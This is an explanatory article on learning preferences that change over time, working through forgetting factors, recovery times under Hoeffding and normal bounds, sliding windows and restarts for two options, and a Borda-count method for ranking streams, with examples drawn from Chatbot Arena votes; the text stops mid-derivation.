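# Learning Preferences That Change: How Estimates That Forget Old Data Recover After a Shift

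## Changing preferences and estimates that forget

Preference learning uses statistics and machine learning to infer how people rank options from the choices they make. Online shops use it to order products, and AI developers use it to train chatbots on people's judgments of their answers. Its standard methods assume that preferences stay the same while the data are collected. When preferences change, the old observations still count, and the learner can keep recommending what people used to like. A common remedy is to reduce the influence of old data by multiplying the weight of each past observation by a fixed number below one at every step. That number determines how fast the learner adapts and how noisy its estimates are.

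### Choices, rankings and ratings

A person can express a preference by choosing between two options, ranking a whole list, or rating each option. Choosing between two takes the least effort. *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (Bong, Li and colleagues, 2020) notes that it is usually much easier to collect pairwise comparisons and derive a ranking from them than to rank everything at once. A full ranking carries more information per answer, since ordering five options settles ten pairs. Ratings are quick to give, but people use the scale in different ways. *Dynamic Ranking with the BTL Model* (Karlé and Tyagi, 2023) gives this as the reason comparisons are often preferred.

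The standards people use to rate answers can also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors read answers from two anonymous language models and pick the better one, call a tie, or say that both are bad. They kept only pairs of models whose versions never changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month on the same pair. Neither the prompts nor changes to the site accounted for the rise. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Visitors became harder to please without changing their minds about which model was better. A learner that used the absolute verdicts would therefore have had outdated data to forget, but one that used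 only the choices between these models would have gained little by forgetting.

Even when preferences stay the same, a person may answer the same question differently on different occasions, and two people often disagree. A *preference distribution* describes this variation by giving each possible answer a probability. It covers one person's variation between occasions and, for a population, the differences between people as well. Most preference data come from populations. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) points out that preference datasets pool the answers of many labelers, who may not agree. A 60–40 split in pooled votes may mean that everyone wavers, or that 60% firmly prefer one option and 40% firmly prefer the other.

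A population's distribution can therefore change because different people join it, even if nobody changes their mind. Chen and colleagues found both kinds of change on Arena. Votes from the same network address, which they used to stand for a single voter, became harsher by 1.90 points a month, and newcomers' first recorded votes were harsher than those of earlier newcomers.

For two options, A and B, one number describes the distribution: the *gap*, g, which is the share preferring one option minus the share preferring the other. A 60–40 split has a gap of 0.2. If the learner records a vote for B as +1 and a vote for A as −1, the mean vote equals the gap in favour of B, and the learner ranks the two options correctly exactly when it gets the sign of that mean right.

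### One score per option

With many options, a separate gap for every pair becomes unwieldy: 100 options make 4,950 pairs. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, needs only one score per option. If options i and j have scores β_i and β_j, then

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β_i − β_j))).

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives the leader 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only differences between scores matter, so statisticians usually make the scores sum to zero.

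This model underlies Chatbot Arena's leaderboard and most of the reward models that score a chatbot's answers during training. It makes the strong assumption that A's results against B and B's results against C determine how often A should beat C. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes and found that it fails for closely related models. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Correcting for this hardly changed the leaderboard's order, so the failure matters more for predicting win rates than for ranking.

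The time-varying version replaces each fixed score β_i with a function of time, β_i(t), and applies the same formula at every moment. Because a single moment may supply only one comparison, or none, the learner has to use data from neighbouring times. How distant those times can safely be depends on how the scores change. Bong and colleagues assume that the win probabilities change smoothly. Li, Wang and Rinaldo (2022), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data*, assume instead that the scores stay constant for long stretches and jump at unknown times.

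An abrupt change in the preference distribution is a *shift*, and a gradual change over many steps is a *drift*. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) measures the speed of a change by the number of samples that arrive before the new state is established. By that measure, the same week-long change is a shift for a learner that receives ten votes a month and a drift for one that receives ten thousand a day.

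Some preferences change quickly and then settle. *PEARL* (2026) includes a test of this pattern, in which users' preferences change quickly for three training epochs, but it leaves out steady, unending drift as unrealistic. That may be right for tastes in products, but the standards of Arena's visitors were still rising after fifteen months.

It is harder to say how common changing preferences are. *MEMOIR* (2026), a paper on product recommendation, describes them as the dominant pattern among Amazon reviewers. But one of the three measures behind that finding is the share of items a user had not reviewed before, and someone who buys a new kind of product has not necessarily changed their taste.

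### Why a plain average gets stuck

Suppose that N people have voted between A and B with a gap of 0.2 in favour of A, and that preferences then reverse overnight, to a gap of 0.2 in favour of B. The learner ranks the two by the plain average of all votes so far. After m new votes the expected average is

0.2 × (m − N) / (m + N),

which stays negative, and so puts A first, until m = N. After a thousand old votes the learner needs a thousand new ones merely to break even, and after a million it needs a million. Even at that point the expected average is zero and the ranking is a coin toss. A website with three years of steady traffic behind it would show the wrong favourite for roughly three more. If the new preference is only half as strong as the old one, the wait doubles.

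This happens because the newest of n observations has a weight of 1/n, so each vote moves the average a little less than the one before. When preferences don't change, this helps, because the average converges to the true value.

Zhao and Zhou (2017), in *Distribution-Free One-Pass Learning*, compared a least-squares learner that weighs all past data equally with a version that forgets, on twenty classification data streams. Forgetting was significantly better on nineteen streams and tied on the other. On one synthetic stream, whose underlying rule passes through nine stages, equal weighting reached 69.7% accuracy and forgetting reached 90.1%. But twelve of the twenty streams were synthetic, and most of those had changes built in. On the eight real streams, the advantage of forgetting ranged from 0.03 to 10.8 percentage points, so the harm from never forgetting varies greatly between streams.

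### The forgetting update

The geometrically weighted average replaces the shrinking weight 1/n by a constant one:

new = ρ·old + (1−ρ)·observation.

Here "old" and "new" are the estimates before and after the observation, and ρ, the *forgetting factor*, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose ρ is 0.9 and the estimate is −0.20, in favour of A. One vote for B moves it to 0.9 × (−0.20) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.08. After repeated updates, an observation k steps old has weight (1−ρ)ρ^k. For ρ = 0.9, the weights are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, starting with the newest observation. The learner stores the current estimate but no past votes.

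After t observations these weights add up to 1−ρ^t, slightly less than one. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Models* (2024) divides by that sum, a correction that matters only early in a stream. The same weights work for Bradley–Terry scores. In 2011, McHale and Morton fitted the time-varying model by letting the influence of each comparison decay exponentially with its age, as Tian, Shi and colleagues (2023) recount in *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model*.

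Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, show that, m observations after a shift, the estimate's expected value is ρ^m times its old level plus (1−ρ^m) times the new one. For an exact reversal, the two parts cancel when ρ^m = 1/2, which takes 7 votes at ρ = 0.9, 69 at ρ = 0.99 and 693 at ρ = 0.999. These counts are the same whether the learner had seen ten thousand votes before the reversal or ten million.

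The *memory length* for a given ρ is 1/(1−ρ), the number of steps it takes for an observation's weight to fall to about 37% of its initial value. Observations older than this together still carry about 37% of the total weight, so the memory length is not a cut-off.

The *effective sample size* of a forgetting estimate is the number of independent observations whose plain average would be equally noisy. The variance of a plain average of n independent observations is the variance of one observation divided by n. For a weighted average, the variance of one observation is instead multiplied by the sum of the squared weights, which here is (1−ρ)/(1+ρ), so the effective sample size is (1+ρ)/(1−ρ). *Online Bootstrap Inference for the Trend of Nonstationary Time Series* (Nagler, Brock and Palm, 2026) stresses that this number depends mainly on the smoothing parameter, not on how much data the learner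 has processed. With ρ = 0.99, an estimate from ten million votes is as noisy as a plain average of 199.

Correlated observations reduce the effective sample size further. Prati and de Faria tracked a classifier's errors on a stream of electricity-market data with ρ = 0.98, for which the formula gives an effective sample size of 99. The errors came in clusters, and the variance was nine times what independence would imply, so the effective sample size was actually about 11. On a stream of airline data, the correction was only about 4%. Votes that one person casts in one sitting could well cluster too.

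A long memory keeps stale data that biases the estimate towards the old preference, while a short memory leaves too few observations to average out the noise, so the choice of ρ is a trade-off. When the gap moves at a steady speed, this bias makes the estimate trail it by that speed times one less than the memory length. The table below assumes a drift of 0.0001 per vote, so a gap of 0.2 for A becomes a gap of 0.2 for B after 4,000 votes. The noise column gives the standard deviation of the estimate when votes are independent and split almost evenly.

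| ρ | Memory length | Effective sample size | Noise | Lag under drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 19 | 0.23 | 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 199 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,999 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

For this drift, the middle row has the smallest total error. If preferences drifted ten times faster, every lag would be ten times larger and a shorter memory would work better, so choosing the best ρ requires some idea of how fast preferences change. Zhao and Zhou advise choosing a memory length over which the data are fairly stable. In their synthetic tests, the memory length that worked well ranged from an eighteenth of the interval between changes to the full interval.

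Forgetting can also be abrupt. A *sliding window* gives equal weight to the last w observations and none to older ones. This removes the old preference completely after w steps, but the learner must store the whole window. Alternatively, the learner can keep a plain average, test continually for a change, and restart from nothing when the test detects one. This method discards no data until it detects a change, but it depends on the detector's accuracy, and small changes are the hardest to detect.

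### What counts as recovery

The break-even figures of 7, 69 and 693 votes describe recovery *on average*, when the expected estimate reaches the right side of zero. An actual estimate at that moment is still wrong about half the time. For most purposes, a better standard is that the ranking be correct *with high probability at a given moment*, meaning at least 1−δ, where δ is the chance of failure the user accepts, say 5%. The *recovery time*, m, is the number of observations after a shift until the ranking meets this standard. It depends on the gap, on ρ and on δ.

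One can also require the ranking to stay correct at every later moment, which is much harder. Nagler and colleagues make the corresponding distinction for confidence intervals. An interval with the right coverage at each single moment will still miss frequently when someone monitors many moments in succession. Their method widens the intervals to keep the right coverage over a whole period, but that period must be finite.

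On an endless stream of noisy votes, a learner with constant forgetting never settles permanently on the correct ranking. At ρ = 0.9, seven votes in a row for A are enough to put A first, however strongly the estimate favoured B beforehand. If 40% of voters prefer A, any block of seven votes has a 0.16% chance of all going to A, and an endless stream contains infinitely many such blocks. At ρ = 0.99 it takes 69 votes in a row, which is extremely unlikely in any one block but still certain to happen eventually. If preferences never change again after the reversal, the plain average does settle permanently on the correct ranking, although it may take years.

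Errors usually come from milder bad luck than a long run. Under a normal approximation with independent votes and a gap of 0.2, the settled learner's ranking is in the wrong order about 19% of the time at ρ = 0.9 and about 0.2% of the time at ρ = 0.99. At ρ = 0.9, the recovery time for a 5% failure probability does not exist, because no number of new votes brings the error that low. The forgetting factor has to be at least about 0.97 for the error to fall to 5%.

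## A single reversed preference, worked through

The simplest case has two options and one reversal. Voters prefer A to B by a gap of g_old for a long time. Then, between one vote and the next, the preference switches to B by a gap of g_new. The learner counts a vote for B as +1 and a vote for A as −1, updates its estimate with a constant forgetting factor ρ, and ranks B first whenever the estimate is above zero. It receives no signal that the preference has changed. The recovery time depends only on ρ, the two gaps and the accepted failure probability δ, and we can derive it with a few lines of algebra and one standard inequality.

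### When the expected estimate changes sign

A long time here means several memory lengths. Votes more than five memory lengths old hold less than 1% of the total weight, so the expected estimate at the shift is very close to −g_old, whatever voters thought earlier. After m more votes, the old votes hold a share ρ^m of the weight and the new ones hold the rest. The expected estimate is then

g_new(1 − ρ^m) − g_old·ρ^m.

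This is zero when ρ^m = g_new / (g_new + g_old). Taking logarithms gives the number of votes at which the sign changes:

m = ln(1 + g_old/g_new) / ln(1/ρ).

When the gaps are equal, the numerator is ln 2, which gives the earlier break-even counts, such as 69 votes at ρ = 0.99. The size of the gap cancels, so a reversed 51–49 preference takes as many votes to break even as a reversed 90–10 preference. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Models* calls this count the half-life and uses it as the usual way to express a forgetting factor. *Rank aggregation for non-stationary data streams* (Irurozki, Perez and colleagues, 2021) derives it for rankings of many items. In *PEARL*, it is the time a running average of prediction errors takes to climb halfway to a new level.

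When the old preference was much stronger than the new one, the wait is longer, but not in proportion. Suppose a 90–10 preference for A gives way to a 55–45 preference for B. The old gap of 0.8 is eight times the new gap of 0.1, and the numerator becomes ln 9. With geometric forgetting at ρ = 0.99, the sign changes after 219 votes instead of 69, about 3.2 times as long. With a plain average, it would take eight new votes to offset each old one, so overcoming a history of a million votes would take eight million. Because no gap can exceed 1, the wait under geometric forgetting has an upper limit for any given new gap. Even if everyone had preferred A before the shift, a new gap of 0.1 would bring the expected estimate to zero after 239 votes.

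### Adding noise

For the ranking to be reliable, the expected estimate has to be far enough above zero that chance rarely drags the actual estimate below it. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 shows how far is enough. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* states it for independent variables X_1, …, X_n, where X_i always lies between a_i and b_i. The probability that their sum exceeds its expected value by t or more is at most

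exp(−2t² / Σ(b_i − a_i)²).

The same bound applies to a sum that falls short by t. The variables need not have the same distribution, so the bound also covers the estimate here, which mixes votes from before and after the shift.

Changing a vote with weight w_i can move a weighted average by at most 2w_i. An appendix to *Complexity of stochastic branch and bound methods for belief tree search* (2009) shows that the probability that a weighted average misses its expected value by ε or more in a given direction is at most exp(−2ε² / (h²Σw_i²)), where h is the range of a single observation, here 2. The weights are squared because, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains, a bounded variable has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution of a certain width, and the squares of these widths add when independent variables are summed.

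For geometric weights, Σw_i² is (1−ρ)/(1+ρ), the reciprocal of the effective sample size. Take equal gaps, g before and g after, so that the expected estimate is g(1−2ρ^m). The ranking is wrong only if the actual estimate falls short of this by the full amount. Once m is past the break-even point, therefore,

P(wrong ranking) ≤ exp( −g²(1−2ρ^m)²(1+ρ) / (2(1−ρ)) ).

For a gap of 0.2 and ρ = 0.99, the bound is 75% after 100 votes, 12% after 200 and just under 5% after 271. It then levels off at 1.9%, however many votes are added, because the term (1−2ρ^m) cannot exceed 1 and the effective sample size stays at 199.

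### The minimum memory

For the bound to be at most δ, the exponent has to reach ln(1/δ) in size. Let n be the effective sample size, and define

c = 2 ln(1/δ) / g².

The condition is then (1−2ρ^m)² ≥ c/n, and solving it for m gives the recovery time:

m ≥ ln( 2 / (1 − √(c/n)) ) / ln(1/ρ).

If the effective sample size n is no larger than c, the condition has no solution, and the guarantee never holds, however long one waits.

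Suppose a 60–40 preference for A becomes a 60–40 preference for B, and the user accepts a 5% chance of error. Then g is 0.2, δ is 0.05 and c is about 150. The memory length must be more than about 75 votes, so the forgetting factor must be above roughly 0.987. The counts in the table come from the two formulas for m, rounded up to whole votes.

| ρ | Effective sample size | Break-even | Recovery time |
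|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 99 | 35 | never |
| 0.987 | 153 | 53 | 405 |
| 0.99 | 199 | 69 | 271 |
| 0.995 | 399 | 139 | 328 |
| 0.999 | 1,999 | 693 | 1,013 |

The shortest memory, ρ = 0.98, has the earliest break-even point, with the expected estimate changing sign after only 35 votes, but the estimate is so noisy that the ranking is never guaranteed to be reliable. At ρ = 0.987 the noise is barely low enough, and the guarantee holds only once the old votes' share of the weight has fallen to 0.5%. At ρ = 0.999 the ranking becomes reliable while the old votes still hold 36% of the weight, but old data fade so slowly that reaching this point takes a thousand votes.

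### The best forgetting factor

Between these extremes lies a value of ρ with the shortest recovery time. Call the memory length L. When L is large, the effective sample size is close to 2L and ln(1/ρ) is close to 1/L. Writing x for √(c/2L), the recovery time becomes

m ≈ c · ln(2/(1−x)) / (2x²).

Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives x/(1−x) = 2 ln(2/(1−x)), whose solution is x ≈ 0.832. The best memory length is therefore about 0.72c, which gives a recovery time of about 1.79c. In the example, the memory length is 108 votes, the recovery time is 268 votes, and ρ is about 0.991. At recovery, the old votes hold about 8% of the weight.

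Recovery time changes little near this optimum, and ρ = 0.99 adds only three votes. Further away, lowering ρ slows recovery much more than raising it does. Lowering ρ from 0.99 to 0.987 adds 134 votes, and a slightly lower value removes the guarantee, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.995 adds only 57.

Both the best memory length and the recovery time are proportional to c, so they grow with the inverse square of the gap, and halving the gap quadruples them. For a 51–49 preference that flips, c is about 15,000, the best memory length is about 10,800 votes and recovery takes about 26,800. Lowering the failure probability δ increases them much less, because δ enters only through a logarithm. In the 60–40 example, lowering δ from 5% to 1% raises the best recovery time from 268 votes to 412, and lowering it to 0.1% raises the time to 618.

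A similar pattern appears in industrial quality control, where engineers use an exponentially weighted average to raise an alarm when a process changes. *Optimal Design and Analysis of the Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Chart* (2013) computed the best weight for the newest observation, which is 1−ρ, for different tolerances of false alarms. As the average time between false alarms rose from 100 observations to 10,000, the best weight fell from 0.138 to 0.049 and the average delay in detecting a real change roughly tripled, from 7.5 observations to 21.9.

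### When the old preference was stronger

With unequal gaps the same derivation gives

m ≥ ln( (1 + g_old/g_new) / (1 − √(c/n)) ) / ln(1/ρ),

where c now uses the new gap only. The old preference therefore has no influence on whether the learner ever recovers. It only adds to the wait, and the addition is the same number of votes for any δ.

Suppose A led by 90–10 before the shift and B leads by 60–40 after it. At ρ = 0.99 the recovery time rises from 271 votes to 362, and at ρ = 0.999 from 1,013 to 1,929. The increase is larger at ρ = 0.999 because the old votes' weight takes longer to halve. The best forgetting factor barely changes, from 0.991 to 0.990, and the best recovery time rises from 268 votes to 361.

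A weak new preference delays the guarantee far more than a strong old one does. If A led by 60–40 and B now leads by only 55–45, c rises to about 600. The guarantee then never holds at ρ = 0.99 or 0.995, and at ρ = 0.999 it holds only after 1,891 votes.

### Restarting at the shift

A learner that knew when the shift happened could discard every earlier vote and take a plain average of the rest. Hoeffding's inequality bounds its chance of error after m new votes by exp(−mg²/2), which falls to δ at m = c. So c is the number of new votes needed to establish the ranking when no old votes are counted. Restarting this way takes 150 votes, compared with 268 for the best forgetting factor, and it would still take 150 if the old preference had been unanimous.

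In practice the learner has to detect the shift from the votes. If it restarts d votes after the shift and discards all earlier votes, it recovers d + 150 votes after the shift. Restarting therefore leads to faster recovery than the best forgetting factor only if the learner detects the shift in fewer than 118 votes. Each false alarm also discards a good estimate and leaves the ranking unreliable for the next 150 votes.

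Detection can also fail completely. In *On the Window Size for Classification in Changing Environments*, Kuncheva and Žliobaitė tried two published detection methods on electricity market records from New South Wales. The task was to predict whether the price was above its average for the preceding 24 hours. Neither method detected a change in any of four versions of the data. The learner kept accumulating old records and predicted worse than learners that used a fixed window of recent records.

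### Using a window instead

A sliding window needs no detector. Suppose it holds w votes, of which m came after the shift. With equal gaps, its expected estimate is g(2m−w)/w and its effective sample size is w. The same steps as before give a recovery time of

m = (w + √(cw)) / 2,

provided that w is at least c. A window of exactly c votes recovers after c votes, as fast as a restart at the known moment. Longer windows take longer, but any length between 150 and about 317 votes matches or beats the best forgetting factor. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, also obtained slightly better guarantees for windows than for geometric forgetting, in a setting where the learner chooses which option to observe.

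That comparison somewhat favours the window, because the best forgetting factor gives an effective sample size of 216, and a window of 150 votes is noisier than that after recovery. Comparing the two at equal noise is fairer. At an effective sample size of 199, recovery takes 271 votes with forgetting and 186 with a window. At 399, the two are almost level, at 328 and 322 votes. At 1,999, forgetting is faster, taking 1,013 votes against 1,274. Forgetting becomes the faster method above an effective sample size of about 425, or 2.8c.

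This is because the two methods weight votes differently. The newest vote has about twice the weight in the geometric average that it has in an equally noisy window, so the average starts to move faster after a shift. But it never drops the old votes entirely, while the window drops them after w steps. The faster start matters more when the memory is long and noise is not the main obstacle, because the ranking can recover while much of the old data still counts. When the memory is close to the minimum, the window has the advantage, because the ranking can't recover until nearly all the old data is gone.

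### What constant storage is worth

Geometric forgetting stores one number per pair of options, while a window has to store its votes. Datar, Gionis and colleagues (2002), in *Maintaining Stream Statistics over Sliding Windows*, showed that an exact count over the last N yes-or-no observations requires memory proportional to N. The oldest observation leaves the window at every step, and a running count alone doesn't record whether that observation was a yes or a no.

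For one pair of options, storing a single number instead of a window of votes saves little memory. A window of 150 votes takes 150 bits, and a single number typically takes 32 or 64. The saving becomes substantial when the preference is weak, since a 51–49 split needs a window of 15,000 votes, or when each observation is a long ranking and the learner follows millions of users. Even then, an approximate window may be good enough. Datar and colleagues group older observations into blocks whose sizes grow in powers of two, and keep only the count and time stamp of each block. For a fixed relative error in the count, memory then grows with the square of log N instead of with the window length N.

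That error matters for votes because the learner needs the difference between the votes for A and the votes for B. When the split is nearly even, small relative errors in the two counts can together be as large as that difference. With 150 votes split 90 to 60, an error of 10% in each count could shrink the lead from 30 votes to 15. With a split of 51 to 49, an error of 2% in each count is enough to erase the lead.

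### Choosing the memory without knowing the gap

The best forgetting factor and the best window both depend on c, and so on the gap that the new preference will have, which nobody knows before the shift. If the learner uses the best ρ for a gap of 0.2 and the new gap is 0.1, the guarantee never holds. Under a normal approximation, the ranking would be wrong about 7% of the time, no matter how many votes arrived. If the learner uses the best ρ for a gap of 0.1 and the new gap is 0.2, recovery takes about 530 votes, twice as long as necessary. It is therefore safer to tune for the smallest gap that matters to the user and accept slower recovery from larger changes. *Optimal Design and Analysis of the Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Chart* takes the same approach when the size of the change is unknown, choosing the weight for the smallest change in the expected range.

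A restart depends less on the gap. The learner can start averaging without knowing it and needs it only to decide when the ranking has become trustworthy. *An Instance-Based Algorithm for Deciding the Bias of a Coin* (2020) solves this problem for a coin with an unknown bias. Its algorithm finds out which side of a given threshold the coin's probability of heads lies on, with failure probability at most δ, and stops by itself. If the distance to the threshold is ε, the expected number of flips is at most proportional to

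(ln ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε².

The double logarithm comes from not knowing the gap, and it grows extremely slowly. The constant of proportionality also matters, so the algorithm may need many more votes than the 150 in the example. But it adapts to the gap it encounters, which no fixed ρ or w can do.

The best memory length also depends on the goal. Kuncheva and Žliobaitė looked for the window with the lowest average error over a whole period around a change, rather than the quickest return to a reliable answer. By their formula, the best window grows with the square root of the length of that period and shrinks as the jump in error at the change gets larger. In their electricity data, no single length worked well throughout. When they kept every tenth record, the error rate was 36.2% with a window of 100 records and 44.3% with a window of one. When they kept every second record, the rates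 were 34.8% and 20.7%, since prices half an hour or an hour apart tend to be on the same side of the average.

### How conservative these numbers are

Hoeffding's inequality holds for every distribution of bounded observations, but this generality means the learner needs more votes. The usual alternative is to treat the estimate as normally distributed. Austern and Mackey (2022), in *Efficient Concentration with Gaussian Approximation*, explain that inequalities like Hoeffding's are valid at any sample size but give unnecessarily wide intervals, while the normal approximation gives the best width for large samples but is not guaranteed to be valid at any finite size.

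With a gap of 0.2, a single vote has a variance of 0.96. Under the normal approximation, the chance of error is 5% when the expected estimate is 1.645 standard deviations above zero. This gives the same formula for m, with c replaced by 1.645² × 0.96 / 0.2², or about 65.

| Method | Recovery, Hoeffding | Recovery, normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.98 | never | 117 |
| ρ = 0.99 | 271 | 154 |
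| ρ = 0.995 | 328 | 242 |
| ρ = 0.999 | 1,013 | 892 |
| Restart at the shift | 150 | 65 |

Adding up the exact binomial probabilities shows that a restart needs 67 votes, which is very close to the normal approximation and less than half the Hoeffding figure. By the time Hoeffding's inequality guarantees an error of at most 5%, the actual error is about 0.6%. The best forgetting factor also falls, to about 0.979, so a factor of 0.98, which seemed unusable under Hoeffding's inequality, is nearly ideal. The best forgetting factor still needs about 1.79 times as many votes as a restart.

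Hoeffding's bound is loose here because it leaves out a factor. The chance that a normal variable falls at least z standard deviations below its mean is roughly exp(−z²/2) divided by 2.5z, and Hoeffding's bound has the exponential without the division. *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004) recounts that the bounds stood unimproved until 1995, when Michel Talagrand inserted such missing factors. Taking the variance of the observations into account gains almost nothing here, because votes split 60–40 have nearly the largest variance that votes can have. *Mathematics of Data Science* points out that Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance, can be much tighter than Hoeffding's, which ignores it, but for the restart it gives a slightly worse figure, 156 votes.

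Both columns assume that votes are independent. If clustering made the variance of the estimate nine times as large, the restart would need about 585 votes under the normal approximation instead of 65. Strong dependence between votes could therefore raise the number needed above even the conservative count from Hoeffding's inequality.

### One moment or every later moment

A recovery time of 271 votes means that the ranking has at most a 5% chance of being wrong at the 271st vote, and at any single vote after it. The chance that the ranking is wrong at least once in the following weeks can be far higher.

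A simple way to cover a whole period is to divide the allowed failure probability by the number of votes in it. To keep the ranking correct throughout 10,000 votes with a probability of 95%, the learner can require an error probability of at most 0.05/10,000 at each vote. This raises c from 150 to about 610. The best memory length becomes about 440 votes, and recovery takes about 1,090 votes, four times as long as when the ranking has to be correct only at a single moment.

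This is wasteful because, at such a setting, two successive estimates share more than 99% of their weight and are usually right or wrong together. For their confidence intervals, Nagler and colleagues divide the period into blocks, each twice as long as the last, and split the failure probability among the blocks, which are far fewer than the moments. Within each block, they use simulated errors to estimate the average's largest deviation.

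After a restart, the effective sample size keeps growing, so the chance of error shrinks with every vote, and the bounds on it for all later votes add up to a finite sum. For a gap of 0.2, the bounds from the 346th vote onwards add up to less than 5%. If preferences do not change again, a learner that restarts at the shift therefore has at least a 95% chance of keeping the correct ranking at every vote from the 346th onwards. Constant forgetting cannot provide this guarantee because its effective sample size stops growing.

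## Borda counts on a stream of rankings

A learner has to get only one sign right when there are two options, but it has to order 45 pairs correctly when there are ten, and each observation may be a voter's full ranking. Irurozki and colleagues extended geometric forgetting to this case. In their setting, rankings arrive one at a time and vary around a shared consensus ranking, which changes abruptly at unknown times. The learner has to find the current consensus. In this section, n is the number of items, and m is still the number of observations since the shift.

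### Rankings scattered around a consensus

The *Kendall distance* between two rankings is the number of pairs of items that they put in opposite orders. The distance between ABC and CAB is 2, because they order two pairs differently: A and C, and B and C. For n items, the largest possible distance is n(n−1)/2, which is the distance between a ranking and its reverse.

The *Mallows model*, which the statistician Colin Mallows introduced in 1957, makes a ranking less likely the further it is from the consensus. If the consensus is π, a voter submits the ranking σ with probability

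p(σ) = exp(−θ·d(σ, π)) / ψ(θ),

where d is the Kendall distance, θ measures how closely voters agree, and ψ(θ) makes the probabilities sum to one. At θ = 0 every ranking is equally likely. It is convenient to write φ for exp(−θ), because each additional pair in the wrong order multiplies the probability by φ. For three items with consensus ABC and φ = 0.5, the probabilities are as follows.

| Ranking | Kendall distance | Probability |
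|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0 | 8/21 |
| BAC, ACB | 1 | 4/21 each |
| BCA, CAB | 2 | 2/21 each |
| CBA | 3 | 1/21 |

Adding up the rows shows that a voter puts A above B with probability 14/21, or 2/3. In general, a voter agrees with the consensus about two neighbouring items with probability 1/(1+φ), wherever the two stand in the ranking. This is a strong assumption, because the model does not fit a population that agrees on its favourites but has no firm opinion about the rest.

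### The Borda count with forgetting

Under the Mallows model, the most likely consensus is the Kemeny ranking, which has the smallest total Kendall distance to the observed rankings. Finding it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly for many items. The *Borda count*, which Jean-Charles de Borda described in 1781, is much faster to compute. It sorts the items by their average rank. With enough rankings from a fixed Mallows model, it converges to the consensus.

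Irurozki and colleagues call their version *uBorda*, for "unbalanced Borda". It gives a ranking that is t steps old the weight ρ^t. When a new ranking σ arrives, the score of each item i becomes

new B(i) = σ(i) + ρ · old B(i).

Multiplying the score by 1−ρ gives a weighted average rank, with the same weights as in the two-option case. Suppose ρ is 0.9 and the average ranks of A and B are 1.6 and 2.0. If the next voter submits BCA, the average becomes 0.9 × 1.6 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.74 for A and 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.90 for B, so A stays ahead by a smaller margin.

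An update takes n multiplications and additions, and sorting the items takes time proportional to n log n. The learner stores n numbers however long the stream is, while a sliding window of w rankings would store w × n numbers.

### The expected rank difference

How easily uBorda can tell two items apart depends on the difference between their expected ranks. If the consensus puts i above j, this difference is

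Δ = E[σ(j)] − E[σ(i)].

In the three-item example, the expected ranks of A, B and C are 11/7, 2 and 17/7, so the gap Δ between the top two is 3/7.

Δ is always positive when i is above j in the consensus. To see why, match each ranking that puts i above j with the ranking that results from exchanging the two. The first of each pair is closer to the consensus and therefore more likely. For neighbours in the consensus, the exchange multiplies the probability by exactly φ, and it follows that

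Δ = (1−φ)/(1+φ) × (average distance in places between the two items).

The fraction is what the gap g would be if the learner counted only how many voters prefer i to j. In the example, the fraction is 1/3 and A and B are 9/7 places apart on average, so the product is again 3/7.

### Recovery on average

Suppose i and j are neighbours in the consensus and exchange places, while everything else stays the same. The rankings from before the shift favour i by Δ on average, and those from after it favour j by Δ. After m new rankings, the expected difference between the weighted average ranks is Δ(1 − 2ρ^m) in favour of j. Theorem 3 of Irurozki and colleagues follows directly. On average, uBorda has the current consensus once

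m > log_ρ 0.5,

which is the two-option break-even count, ln 2 / ln(1/ρ). Neither the number of items nor the agreement among voters affects it. One inequality in the printed proof points the wrong way, but the result is correct.

### Recovery with high probability

Theorem 5 adds noise. As printed, it puts the number of rankings that uBorda needs, for a failure probability δ, at

m > log_ρ( 0.5 − [(1−ρ)² / √(1−ρ²)] · n√(0.5 ln(1/δ)) / Δ ).

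The logarithm of x to base ρ is ln x / ln ρ. A larger noise term makes the argument smaller, which makes m larger because ρ is below one.

The noise term is too small, and the error comes from mixing two scales. Lemma 4 of the same paper uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit how far an item's weighted *average* rank strays from its expected value. For a long stream this limit is

ε = (n−1)(1−ρ) · √( ln(2/δ) / (2(1−ρ²)) ),

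which is correct. The factor 1−ρ is there because an average is 1−ρ times a sum. The proof of Theorem 5 then compares ε with the expected difference between the weighted *sums*, Δ(1−2ρ^m)/(1−ρ). The deviation of a sum is larger than that of the average by a factor of 1/(1−ρ), and the proof leaves this factor out. Solving the inequality for m then produces (1−ρ)² where there should be a single 1−ρ.

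The proof also bounds the deviations before and after the shift separately and treats their sum as equal to the deviation of the whole stream. The squares of the deviations of independent parts add, so the sum of the two separate bounds is larger. Irurozki and colleagues replaced the equals sign with "greater than or equal to" in their manuscript of the 2021 version. That makes the line true, but a value that exceeds the smaller quantity may still not exceed the larger one.

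Applying Hoeffding's inequality once, to the difference between the two items' ranks, avoids both problems. In any single ranking this difference lies between −(n−1) and n−1. Dividing it by n−1 gives a number between −1 and 1 whose mean is Δ/(n−1) in one direction before the shift and in the other after it. That is the reversed preference of the previous section, with votes that can also take values between −1 and 1. The two-option bound therefore holds with

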